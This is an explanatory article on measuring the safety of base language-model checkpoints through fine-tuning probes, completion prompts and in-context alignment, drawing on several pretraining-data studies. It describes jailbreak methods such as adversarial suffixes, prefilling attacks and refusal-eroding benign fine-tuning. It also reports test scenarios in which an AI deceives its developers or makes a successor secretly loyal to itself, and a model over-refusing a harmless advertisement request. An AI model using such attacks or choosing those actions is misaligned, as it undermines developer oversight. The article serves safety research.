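# Measuring the safety of pretrained language model checkpoints with light fine-tuning and in-context prompts

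## Why a pretrained checkpoint's safety is hard to read

Developers of large language models choose their training text partly by experiment. They train several small models on different datasets, score each one, and prefer the dataset whose model scored best. This is routine for general knowledge. Safety is harder to score because the usual measure is whether a model declines harmful requests, and the models in these experiments are base models, which have finished pretraining but have not been trained to act as assistants. In principle, a base model only continues text and does not answer or decline requests.

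Researchers have two main ways around this. They can give every model the same small amount of assistant training before testing it, or they can leave the weights alone and put a fixed prompt of example conversations before each request. The choice can affect which dataset looks safest.

### What comes back from a harmful request

When a base model is given a one-line request for help breaking into a house, it treats the line as the start of a document and produces a likely continuation. It writes more questions if the line reads like an item from a list of questions. If the line reads like the start of a forum thread, the model may write replies from several invented users, one disapproving and another giving tips. Weaker models sometimes just repeat the line. Some continuations answer the request, and some refuse it in stock chatbot phrases, which the model may have learned from web pages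 that quote a chatbot.

Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues counted such refusals in *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024). They gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and to the chat model built on each, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a common refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the time on average, and the chat models 90%. Refusals from the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models often sounded much like a finished chatbot's, while those from LLaMA 1, whose web text predates the release of ChatGPT, tended to be short and blunt. In a follow-up test reported in the comments under the post, Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers, and 100% when it also described a helpful and polite assistant. The weights were the same in both cases, so there is no reason to prefer either figure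 as Pythia's refusal rate.

Newer base models differ just as widely among themselves. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) found that a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 direct harmful requests, while a LLaMA base model refused 47.5% and Ministral refused 29.5%.

A pretrained checkpoint's outputs are poor previews of the assistant that someone might build on it. If the model writes a tip as an invented forum user, this shows that it can produce the tip and gives such a user some probability. But later training will favour one of the many characters the model can imitate, and that character may never give the tip. Refusals are no more reliable as evidence, because the model may be repeating a phrase from the web or may be unable to answer. The untuned model in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), for example, "refused" every harmful Hausa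 prompt largely because it could barely write Hausa.

### From text prediction to an assistant

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Many developers now finish with midtraining, a shorter stage on selected data with a falling learning rate.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example requests paired with the desired answers. If some of those answers decline harmful requests, the model learns to decline them too. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) followed one model from OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open model family, through its released stages. The base checkpoint rarely refused, while the SFT checkpoint and all later ones refused nearly every harmful prompt in the test.

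Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred to the other. The usual light method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For any answer $y$ to a request $x$, it tracks how much this stage has raised the answer's log-probability:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training then minimises a loss that depends on the gap between the two answers:

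$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbf{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y^+) - \Delta(y^-))\big)\big]$$

The preferred answer is $y^+$ and the other is $y^-$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The loss falls as the model's probability of $y^+$, relative to the frozen copy's, rises more than its probability of $y^-$ does. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the difference between these two changes to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the copy.

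Assistant training also teaches a model its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. A base model may never have been trained on these markers. Kissane and colleagues found that the Qwen 1.5 base model worked with its family's template, while the Gemma 2 base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until they changed the labels slightly. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a small Qwen3 base model returned gibberish to prompts in chat format. A tester who uses the finished assistant's template on a base model may therefore learn mostly that the markers are unfamiliar to it.

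The relevant comparisons are data ablations, experiments that change only the training data. The model saved at the end of each run is an ablation checkpoint. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the amount and kind of text about AI systems they saw. Each model took about 20,000 hours of H100 GPU time. Other designs use less compute by starting from a partly trained model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the "microanneals" used for the Allen Institute's latest model family. They continue training on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compare the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

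Refusal is hard to test in such an experiment because it presupposes a conversation in which one party asks and another, with a settled role, declines. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) notes that base models "are not trained to take turns or follow instructions", so it had to give them the opening of a self-description before it could study any character in them. It took a direction in the internal activations of two assistant models that corresponds to the assistant persona, and shifted the activations of the matching base models along it. Their completions moved towards helpful human types. This suggests that the assistant inherits a good deal from the people represented in the pretraining data, which is the reason to expect that data to matter for safety at all.

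Tice and colleagues define a base model's "alignment prior" as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that it draws from when conditioned to act as a particular persona. This prior is hard to measure because testers can observe it only by conditioning the model, and the prompt or fine-tuning they use also affects the model's behaviour.

### Three questions and five kinds of probe

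A team with several ablation checkpoints may want to know how each one behaves now if people will use the base weights directly, or if it wants to monitor safety during pretraining. More often, the team wants to know how each checkpoint will behave after standard tuning, since the product is an assistant. It may also want to know how well good behaviour survives further training, because customers fine-tune models and developers add training stages. Even benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data such as school mathematics, can weaken refusals as a side effect.

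Safety tests can give different answers for the same set of checkpoints. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested its models straight after pretraining, after SFT, and after further benign fine-tuning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) kept those three stages and varied how far into pretraining the safety data first appeared. The start time for the safety data that looked safest depended on the stage of testing and the method of generating text from the model.

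That second dependence is why it helps to define a probe broadly, as the whole fixed procedure by which someone reads a checkpoint's safety: any tuning, the prompt, the template, the decoding method, the test questions and the judge. The refusal rate looks simple on paper. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, write it for a model $\theta$ and a set of requests $B$ as

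$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{1}\{\theta \text{ refuses } x\}$$

which is just the share of requests that the model declines. Everything difficult sits inside the braces. For their main results, Lu and colleagues let the model write 64 tokens, always taking the likeliest one, and searched the opening characters for any of ten refusal phrases. Sam and colleagues drew each token at random from the ten likeliest, stopped at 256, averaged over five samples, and had another model judge whether the answer was harmful.

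Sam and colleagues instead measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the judge decided the model had fulfilled. A lower ASR is safer. ASR and the refusal rate on harmful requests need not add up to 100%, because an off-topic answer neither refuses the request nor fulfills it. Careful teams also measure over-refusal, the rate at which a model declines harmless requests, often ones that merely sound harmful, because a model that declined everything would otherwise look ideal.

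Five families of probe are in common use.

| Probe | What it changes in the model | Rough cost | Question it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion prompts | Nothing | Generating and judging text | What the checkpoint does now |
| Fixed SFT recipe | The weights | Lu and colleagues: 100,000 examples, 1B model, two A100 GPUs. Tice and colleagues: 2.15 million conversations, 6.9B model | What it will do after standard tuning |
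| SFT, then preference tuning | The weights, twice | The above plus 60,000 answer pairs (Lu) or 270,000 (Tice) | The same, closer to a finished assistant; also how much refusal the second stage removes |
| SFT, then benign fine-tuning | The weights, twice | SFT plus, typically, one pass over a set of school mathematics problems | How well the behaviour survives |
| In-context alignment | Nothing | Generating and judging text, with a longer prompt each time | What it does now when a prompt casts it as an assistant |

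Completion prompts suit base models because these models are trained to continue text. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as openings of text and counted how often the model continued them harmfully. The scores are mostly useful for comparisons within one experiment, because they can differ widely between experiments. An ordinary base model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 44% on these prompts in *Safety Pretraining*, while the baseline in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) had an ASR of 9.89% on the same prompt set.

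A fixed recipe applies the same tuning data, in the same order and with the same settings, to every checkpoint, so any remaining difference should come from pretraining. The result behaves like an assistant, which is what most people want to test. But the tuning data usually contains refusals. Lu and colleagues say that the refusal they study comes from their SFT data and not from the pretraining text they vary. If the recipe teaches every checkpoint to refuse almost everything harmful, the scores bunch together and the checkpoints become harder to tell apart. They also warn in their abstract that a checkpoint "should not be evaluated by its post-SFT behavior alone".

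Benign fine-tuning can restore differences between scores that have bunched together, but it adds noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that the measured loss of safety varies, often substantially, with the base model, the dataset, the number of passes over the data and even the random seed. A single run per checkpoint is therefore weak evidence for a ranking.

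In-context alignment makes a base model answer like an assistant by putting instructions and example conversations in the prompt. URIAL is the standard version. The method takes little compute and leaves the weights unchanged, which makes it attractive for comparing many checkpoints. However, a short description of an assistant moved Pythia from 13% to 100%, so the score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

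The compute used for tuning matters more in small experiments than in large ones. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, figures from Ettinger and colleagues imply nearly a million GPU-hours for the main pretraining stage and about 9,000 for one SFT run, or roughly 1%. In small ablations, the share can be much larger. The SFT stage of Tice and colleagues uses about 4 billion tokens, close to half the length of a 10-billion-token microanneal, and the Olmo team ran 80 microanneals on mathematics data alone. The team kept SFT for its larger tests of whole candidate mixes.

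### Base models that already follow instructions

Midtraining has blurred the line between base models and assistants, which the discussion so far has assumed is clear. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes instruction data as a usual part of this stage, and reports that as little as 1% of it markedly reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats instructions as one of five popular kinds of midtraining data, alongside code, mathematics, general question answering and high-quality web text. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the midtraining pool for OLMo 2 contains 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a large collection of language tasks phrased as instructions with answers.

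Olmo 3 is the best-documented case. Of its 100 billion midtraining tokens, 5% come from FLAN and 1.1% from the SFT data of an earlier assistant, Tülu 3. About another 8% are thinking traces, which are worked reasoning generated by other models. Ettinger and colleagues included this material to prepare the model for later tuning, but it also improved benchmark scores before that tuning. In a test on an intermediate mix, the average score on base-model benchmarks was 50.7 with the instruction and thinking data and 48.8 without. Developers therefore have a reason unrelated to safety to keep such data in.

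The team left chat markers out of the instruction data. When the data included them, the base model began to emit them in its own answers, which broke automatic parsing of those answers, and its score on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 49.43 to 0. A template in ordinary words lowered the score by only a few points, but the team eventually chose to separate the turns with blank lines. The released base model has therefore seen well over a million examples of assistant behaviour in a format that looks like plain text.

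When comparing datasets, it is safest to give every checkpoint the same midtraining. The shared instruction data will then raise or lower all the scores together, though it may also mask some of the effects of pretraining. If only some checkpoints get this data, a probe will measure their practice at being an assistant along with any effect of the dataset under test. Sometimes that practice is the treatment being tested, as when Maini and colleagues put conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests directly into their pretraining text. Tice and colleagues planned to test their base models with two-choice questions, so they added a billion tokens of multiple-choice material to every model's midtraining to make the format familiar.

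## Safety Pretraining: three readings of the same checkpoints

In April 2025 Maini and colleagues aimed to show that a developer can build safety into a model through its pretraining text. They trained several small models on differently treated web data and tested each one as a base model, after safety tuning, and after benign fine-tuning. The models differed widely as base models and after benign fine-tuning, but hardly differed after safety tuning. A team that tested them only after safety tuning would have concluded that the data treatment did not improve safety.

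### What the models saw in pretraining

All the models have 1.7 billion parameters and use the architecture and training settings of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The standard model was trained on SmolLM2's usual sources: FineWeb-Edu, which contains web pages selected for educational value, plus synthetic textbooks, mathematics and programming questions. For the other models, the team handled the web text differently depending on how harmful it was. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a smaller classifier each scored the passages from 0 (harmless) to 5, and the team used the higher score because they preferred false alarms to misses.

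Passages scoring 0 went into the training data unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote passages scoring 1 to 3 so that they kept the facts but explained what was harmful or sensitive about them. In one published example, the caption of a 1920 lynching postcard becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Passages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. The team also turned those dialogues into articles like those on educational websites, and named this set moral education.

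Some models also learned a warning tag. The team inserted a special token into harmful passages at random positions, up to 5% of the passage's length, and never into harmless ones. A model trained this way comes to expect the tag when text turns harmful, and a decoding method called SafeBeam makes use of that. SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations going at once. For each candidate $y$ it looks one token ahead and computes

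$$p_\tau(y) = p(\tau \mid y)$$

the probability that the tag $\tau$ would come next. It throws away the half of the candidates with the highest values, then keeps the likeliest of the rest. SafeBeam leaves the weights alone, but it belongs to the probe, and it only makes sense for a model that has seen the tag.

### The tuning recipe

The fine-tuning data came from three datasets. UltraChat-200k, a set of chatbot conversations, taught the models to follow instructions. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, two safety datasets from the Allen Institute, taught them to handle harmful requests, including disguised ones. Refusal examples made up about 10% of the mix. The team included safety data because they wanted to know what safer pretraining adds beyond ordinary safety tuning, and a model tuned without refusals would have been a weak baseline.

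Sam and colleagues, whose follow-up uses the same three datasets, fine-tuned for one pass over the data with a batch size of four and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Fine-tuning took about four hours on four H100 GPUs, roughly 0.3% of the compute used to pretrain one model, which took six or seven days on 32 H100s.

Maini and colleagues used the same tuning recipe for every model, with one exception. Models that had seen the warning tag in pretraining also got some tagged completions from WildGuardMix, so that they would keep responding to the tag after tuning. The team also gives 10% as the size of this addition, which is separate from the 10% of refusal data that every model received. The exception is reasonable because SafeBeam doesn't work if the model forgets the tag. However, the standard model and a tagged one then differ in some of their tuning data as well as their pretraining text.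 If the tester also switches to SafeBeam, the decoding differs too.

### From 44% to near zero to 38.8%

The first reading used completion prompts, which Maini and colleagues released as JB-Completions. For example, a request for help forging a prescription might become the first half of a sentence explaining how to do it. The standard base model continued 44% of the prompts harmfully, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model.

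The JB-Completions prompts suit this training data fairly well. Safety Pretraining produced over 100 billion tokens of rewritten text in which sensitive ideas come with context and a warning, and a model trained on a lot of it can readily continue a harmful opening in a harmless way. This is a real effect of the data on how the model writes documents, but it is weaker evidence about whether an assistant built on the model would refuse a request, because the prompts don't contain requests.

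The second reading came after tuning and used direct requests from four standard benchmarks: HarmBench, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a set from a trojan-detection contest. Every model now had an ASR near zero. Maini and colleagues call this apparent safety misleading because of their third reading. They trained each tuned model further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with no safety data, and then repeated the same harmful requests. The standard model's ASR rose to 38.8%, while the best safety-pretrained model's was 8.4%.

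Those last two figures are the headline result. The 38.8% is the ASR of an ordinary safety-tuned model after further training on arithmetic word problems. The abstracts of the paper and of the version Maini and colleagues published at NeurIPS give the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% without mentioning this mathematics training, so a reader could easily take 38.8% for the ASR of an ordinary safety-tuned model without it.

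"Near zero" is also a loose description. Maini and colleagues write that the standard model's ASR nearly quadrupled during the mathematics training. If it ended at 38.8%, it must have started at around 10%, which is low but leaves some room for differences between checkpoints. Detecting small differences between such low rates takes many test questions.

The safety results would mean little if the safer models simply declined everything. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, Maini and colleagues found that safety pretraining did not increase over-refusal. *Beyond Safe Data* tested SafeLM, the model they released, on 300 ordinary requests and found it less helpful than that study's own standard model. A judge rated SafeLM helpful 88.7% of the time, against 93.7% for the standard model. SafeLM declined to write an advertisement for diapers, saying it could not help promote children's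 products. But the two models differed in both tuning data and pretraining data, so either could have caused these results.

### Why the differences disappear and come back

Direct harmful requests are the easiest kind to refuse, and the recipe's safety datasets contain many similar ones. Training on these datasets therefore brings ASR close to zero whether or not the model had already partly learned to refuse such requests in pretraining.

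A quantity that Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, use to study chat models makes this more exact. Before a model writes the first token of its answer to a request $x$, it gives every possible token $t$ a score $z(x)_t$. Take the best score among tokens that typically open a refusal, the set $\mathcal{R}$, and subtract the best score among tokens that typically open a compliant answer, the set $\mathcal{C}$:

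$$m(x) = \max_{t\in\mathcal{R}} z(x)_t - \max_{t\in\mathcal{C}} z(x)_t$$

If the margin $m(x)$ is positive, the model leans towards refusing. ASR is roughly the share of harmful requests with a negative margin, so it depends only on the sign of each margin and not on its size. Two checkpoints can both have an ASR of zero even if one has wide margins and the other has margins so thin that even a small disturbance would make them negative.

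Benign fine-tuning is such a disturbance. Guo and colleagues trained a safety-tuned model on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then examined the scores at each layer. The refusal signal still grew through the later layers, much as before, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher, so the margin never became positive. Across the models and datasets they tried, 100 harmless examples could raise the ASR from almost zero to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions, their control, fell by only about 10%.

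On this view, the mathematics training in Maini and colleagues' experiment reduces every model's margin, and the models with small margins fail first. This fits the results well, but Guo and colleagues worked with chat models and did not compare pretraining datasets, so applying their findings to this experiment is an inference.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), in its survey of the field, describes a proposed explanation for safety loss called "elasticity". On this account, pretraining involves so much more data than tuning that further training quickly pulls the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. If this is right, the benign fine-tuning used in the third reading is close to an ideal probe for comparing pretraining datasets, because it undoes the earlier tuning and exposes the pretrained behaviour. Maini and colleagues' figures seem to fit this explanation. The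 standard model has an ASR of 44% before tuning and 38.8% after the mathematics training, and the safety-pretrained model has 11% and 8.4%. But the figures before tuning come from text openings and those after the mathematics training come from direct requests, so their closeness may be a coincidence.

Guo and colleagues locate the damage mainly in the last layers, where the model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal, and they find that the recognition survives. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut the ASR by 50% without changing the weights. If this is the main mechanism, the third reading measures how strongly a model connects recognising harm with refusing. A pretraining corpus full of refusal dialogues should strengthen that connection through practice. If a corpus makes a model safer in some other way, for example by leaving out dangerous knowledge,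 the third reading might show little of that improvement.

The third reading also depends on how the extra training is done. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K weakened refusals substantially in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one pass over Dolly, another harmless instruction dataset, left Llama 3.1 8B with a harmfulness score of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 and two larger Qwen models with scores of 0.20 and 0.22. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the weights, delays the collapse when there is little data but protects less as the data grows. Two teams that both report "ASR after benign fine-tuning" may therefore have changed their models by very different amounts.

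Even within one experiment, fine-tuning on the same mathematics data could change the weights of some checkpoints more than others for reasons unrelated to safety. Maini and colleagues' base models solved between 4.7% and 7.7% of GSM8K problems, and the model trained with refusal and moral education data solved the fewest. Earlier work on fine-tuning and safety found that the random seed also adds variation.

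### Ranking the ingredients by one test

Maini and colleagues used the third reading by default for their ablations because they considered it the informative one. They built up the pretraining data step by step, tuned each model, then trained it on GSM8K and recorded the ASR.

| Pretraining text | ASR after tuning and GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% |
| Only passages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
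| Adding rewritten passages (scores 1 to 3) | 33.6% |
| Adding refusal dialogues (scores 4 and 5) | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% |

The second row is surprising because keeping only the safest text made the model less safe than leaving the web data unfiltered. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the evidence here is a gap of five percentage points on a single probe, which may favour models trained on examples of refusal.

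They also conclude that moral education brought the largest gain, but it lowered the ASR by only 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten passages, each measured from the row above. The refusal dialogues made the largest proportional cut, removing about a quarter of the remaining ASR. Because the team added the ingredients in only one order, the 5.1 points measure the effect of moral education on a model that already has the refusals. Its effect alone might be larger or smaller.

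The table stops at 20.0%, so the headline figure of 8.4% must belong to a model that also had the warning tags. It is hard to establish how much of that last drop came from the tags in pretraining, because the tagged model also had additional tagged examples in tuning, and Maini and colleagues do not state in the text whether they used SafeBeam to get the 8.4%. In a related comparison they report, a model with standard pretraining that was given the tag only during tuning had an ASR of about 30% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, while a model with the tag in pretraining had about 8%.

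Safety Pretraining takes this as proof that the tag has to go in early. The comparison does suggest that tagged tuning data can't replace the full treatment, though it also suggests that the data has some effect, since 30% is well below the standard model's 38.8%. But the model at 8% also seems to have been trained on the rewritten passages, refusals and moral education, and the model at 30% was not. Isolating the tag would require a model trained on all the treated text, with no tags in pretraining and the tagged examples in tuning. If that model scored close to 20%, the pretraining tags would explain why the 8% model scored lower.

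*Beyond Safe Data* found that deleting harmful text worked better than rewriting it, the reverse of what Maini and colleagues found. It used models with 135 million parameters and a toy world of invented drugs and symptoms, in which the only harmful content is advice on how to cause a bad outcome. After tuning, all the models refused direct harmful requests. Benign fine-tuning then raised the ASR to 43.2% for the model whose harmful text the researchers had deleted and 62.0% for the one whose harmful text they had rewritten with a warning. The rewriting used a simple template, and the benign training consisted of safe questions in the same format as the harmful ones, a much closer match than school mathematics. These differences may well explain the reversal, but they also show that a claim that rewriting is safer than filtering depends on many experimental choices.

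### When the safety data should start

Sam and colleagues kept the treatments but varied when they added the treated data. They first trained each model on only the safest web text, then added it after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion pretraining tokens. A fourth model, labelled 100%, never received any. They ran one series of models with the warning tags and one without. Then they repeated the three readings, once with ordinary sampling and once with SafeBeam. They also attacked the tuned models with adversarial suffixes, near-gibberish strings that an algorithm optimises to make a model begin its answer with "Sure".

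| Stage tested | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After tuning and GSM8K | About 20% | 0% |
| After tuning, under adversarial suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, a team that tested only base models could reasonably have picked a start at 60%. After the mathematics training, 60% is no longer the best start. Sam and colleagues favour about 20% at that stage in their text, but their chart caption lists 0% alongside it. With SafeBeam, 0% is best at all three stages unless someone attacks the model, in which case the later starts are much more robust. So no start time is best in every case, even with a fixed decoding method.

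The two decoding methods may give different results because ordinary sampling shows what the model tends to write, while SafeBeam depends on how well the model detects that a text is turning harmful, since it acts on the predicted probability of the tag. Sam and colleagues tested that ability separately by training linear classifiers on the models' internal activations to separate safe passages from unsafe ones. The classifiers did best on the models that had seen the treated data from the start, especially with tags. Early tagging seems to help a model distinguish harmful text from safe text. SafeBeam can use that distinction to make the output safer, but under ordinary sampling the model can still write harmful text.

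It is less clear why a delay should help ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that safety training has a deeper effect once a model's language ability is stable. But a later start also means less training on the treated mixture, which makes the effects of timing and quantity hard to separate. A model that starts at 0% trains on the mixture for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a 20% start and 240 billion for a 60% start. The researchers respond that more treated data did not steadily produce safer models, so quantity cannot fully explain the results.

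That argument would be stronger with repeated pretraining runs. The paper describes only one run for each variant, so its results don't show how much the ASR would change if the same model were pretrained with a different random seed. The shaded bands on the ASR charts show only the spread over five rounds of sampling from the same model, and the SafeBeam results have no bands because SafeBeam always gives the same output. The up-and-down pattern across four start times could reflect a real optimum at 20%, but noise would often produce a similar pattern. The broader finding, that safe-only data gives the least safe base model under ordinary sampling, is better supported because it agrees with Maini and colleagues' result after GSM8K. The agreement is only partial, though, since Sam and colleagues had no model trained on raw web data for comparison.

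Repeating the pretraining would take about 5,000 GPU-hours per model, while repeating the fine-tuning takes about 16. Repeating the fine-tuning five times with different seeds would add less than 2% to the compute for each checkpoint and would at least show how much of the spread comes from the fine-tuning.

### The same prompts with another baseline

*Beyond Safe Data*, from June 2026, tries a different treatment and reuses JB-Completions to test it. The researchers split each pretraining document into segments of around 100 words, had a small safety model judge each segment safe or unsafe, and inserted the verdict after it. They also added an end-of-text token after each unsafe verdict, so that the model being pretrained would learn to stop writing there. Training on such text is meant to make the model keep checking its own writing.

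On the completion prompts, their standard base model had an ASR of 9.89%. The model with safety verdicts had 2.92%, and a variant that added short hints connecting one segment to the next had 1.01%. The ordering is clear within this experiment, but comparing these rates with Maini and colleagues' results leads to an absurd conclusion. The standard model, which had no special treatment, would be slightly safer than Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model, which had an ASR of 11%.

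Both experiments used the same 1.7-billion-parameter architecture, so size and design cannot explain the gap. The standard model in *Beyond Safe Data* was trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu alone. Maini and colleagues trained their models for longer on a broader mixture that included code and synthetic textbooks. A model with less training may write fewer continuations coherent enough for a judge to call harmful. The judge or the sampling may also have differed between the experiments. Running the base checkpoints from both experiments through one pipeline would show how much each of these differences matters.

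In the second reading, the models again scored about the same. After tuning, the standard model, the model with verdicts and SafeLM all had near-zero ASRs on JB-Completions and on a set of direct requests. A different team used a different recipe, built on the Tülu 3 data, so the similar scores are not specific to Maini and colleagues' mix.

To tell the models apart, the researchers used a prefilling attack, in which the tester writes the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. They tested four models, one for each combination of pretraining text with or without verdicts and tuning data with or without verdicts.

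| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in tuning | Harmful answers under prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

The first two rows suggest a problem with using a strictly fixed tuning recipe. The base model with verdicts was clearly safer than the standard one on completion prompts, but the advantage disappeared when both received the same plain tuning. On one of the adversarial suffix tests, the model with verdicts even did worse, with 60.2% harmful answers against 35.7% for the standard model. *Beyond Safe Data* attributes this to the mismatch between pretraining text full of verdicts and tuning data without any. When the tuning data has verdicts too, pretraining with verdicts helps again, cutting harmful answers from 17.7% to 7.5%.

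The third readings were just as easy to change. In the main fine-tuning test, the researchers added about 30 of the original tuning examples to the mathematics data and began each answer with the marker that starts a verdict. The model with verdicts had an ASR of zero with these two aids and 20.75% without them. Guo and colleagues likewise found that a few safety examples can restore refusals, so a benign fine-tuning result is hard to interpret unless the team reports exactly what was in the data.

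Training on openly harmful data raised ASR above 75% for both the standard model and SafeLM, even with the 30 examples mixed in. A probe that breaks nearly every model ranks checkpoints as poorly as one that breaks none. Mathematics training is useful largely because its ASR falls between these extremes.

The four-way table can also handle Maini and colleagues' extra tagged data. Tuning each checkpoint with a recipe matched to its pretraining shows what the treatment can do, while tuning both with the same recipe shows what survives when later developers ignore the treatment. Both are reasonable to measure, and once the two checkpoints exist, filling in all four cells takes only two more tuning runs. Comparing the last two rows then measures the effect of the pretraining data with the tuning data held equal.

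## Alignment Pretraining and toxic training data: rankings that reverse after tuning

Tuning hid most of the differences between checkpoints in the *Safety Pretraining* experiments, but in *Alignment Pretraining* it changed their order. The checkpoint that chose badly most often as a base model did better than the ordinary one after tuning. An earlier experiment with text from the forum 4chan found a similar effect for toxic language. The proposed explanation was that a model has to learn what bad behaviour is before training can remove that behaviour, and people now often use this as an argument against filtering pretraining data.

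### Four models and a forced choice

Tice and colleagues asked whether models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI. Web text includes a lot of fiction and safety research in which AI systems deceive their makers or seize power. A model told that it is an AI might behave the same way. The team calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Each of the four models was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The unfiltered model used this text unchanged. For the filtered model, the team removed every document that matched a blocklist of AI terms, about 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to replace them. The blocklist included neutral phrases such as "machine learning", so this model's training data contained little about AI of any kind. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic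 documents, such as news stories, research papers and film synopses, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

The test has 4,174 scenarios, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from published material on AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The prompt states that the model is an AI, lists the two actions as A and B, and ends with an open bracket, so the model's next token is its answer. The team asked each question in eight formats, using four layouts with the options in both orders. A base model can answer this way even if it can't hold a conversation, especially after midtraining that included a billion tokens of multiple-choice data.

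A base model's "alignment prior" is its mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour when it plays a given role, and it can differ between roles. This test measures the prior for the role of an AI, and only in situations where the options are already spelled out.

Of the questions, 2,671 come from articles, blog posts and podcasts. The synthetic documents cover the same scenarios as these questions, with about 2,800 documents per question in each set. The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after tuning.

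| Pretraining text | Articles, base | Articles, tuned | Articles, tuned, with "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt | Textbook, base | Textbook, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% | 39.6% | 29.2% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| Misalignment text added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% | 40.1% | 19.0% |
| Alignment text added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 9.6% |

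Among the base models, the added alignment text had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. Filtering also helped, but much less. The misalignment text raised the rate by six points on the article questions and made no real difference on the textbook ones.

The alignment result probably depends on how closely the documents resemble the test. In a side experiment, public-domain novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion improved the base model much less than the scenario documents did. The team suggests that most of the tokens in a story go to plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't generalise from a kind AI character in a novel to a decision about its own shutdown.

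Rates near 50% are hard to interpret because guessing also gives 50%. If a model guesses on a share $g$ of the questions and picks the misaligned action in a share $m$ of the rest, its measured rate is

$$M = \frac{g}{2} + (1-g)\,m$$

A model that guessed on 80% of questions and chose badly on a quarter of the others would score 45%, the same as the unfiltered model. Swapping the order of the options cancels out a bias toward the first one, but it can't distinguish a model that is guessing from one whose preferences are evenly split. The test can detect a preference, since some of the team's other models scored over 70%. But the 45% and 51% at the top of the base ranking may reflect quite different mixtures of guessing and bad choices.

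### The order after tuning

The fixed recipe follows Olmo 3's. SFT makes two passes over 2.15 million conversations, with multiple-choice questions in chat form mixed in. DPO then makes one pass over about 260,000 or 270,000 answer pairs, roughly 26,000 of them about safety. The main text gives 150,000 safety conversations, but the breakdown by dataset adds up to about 110,000.

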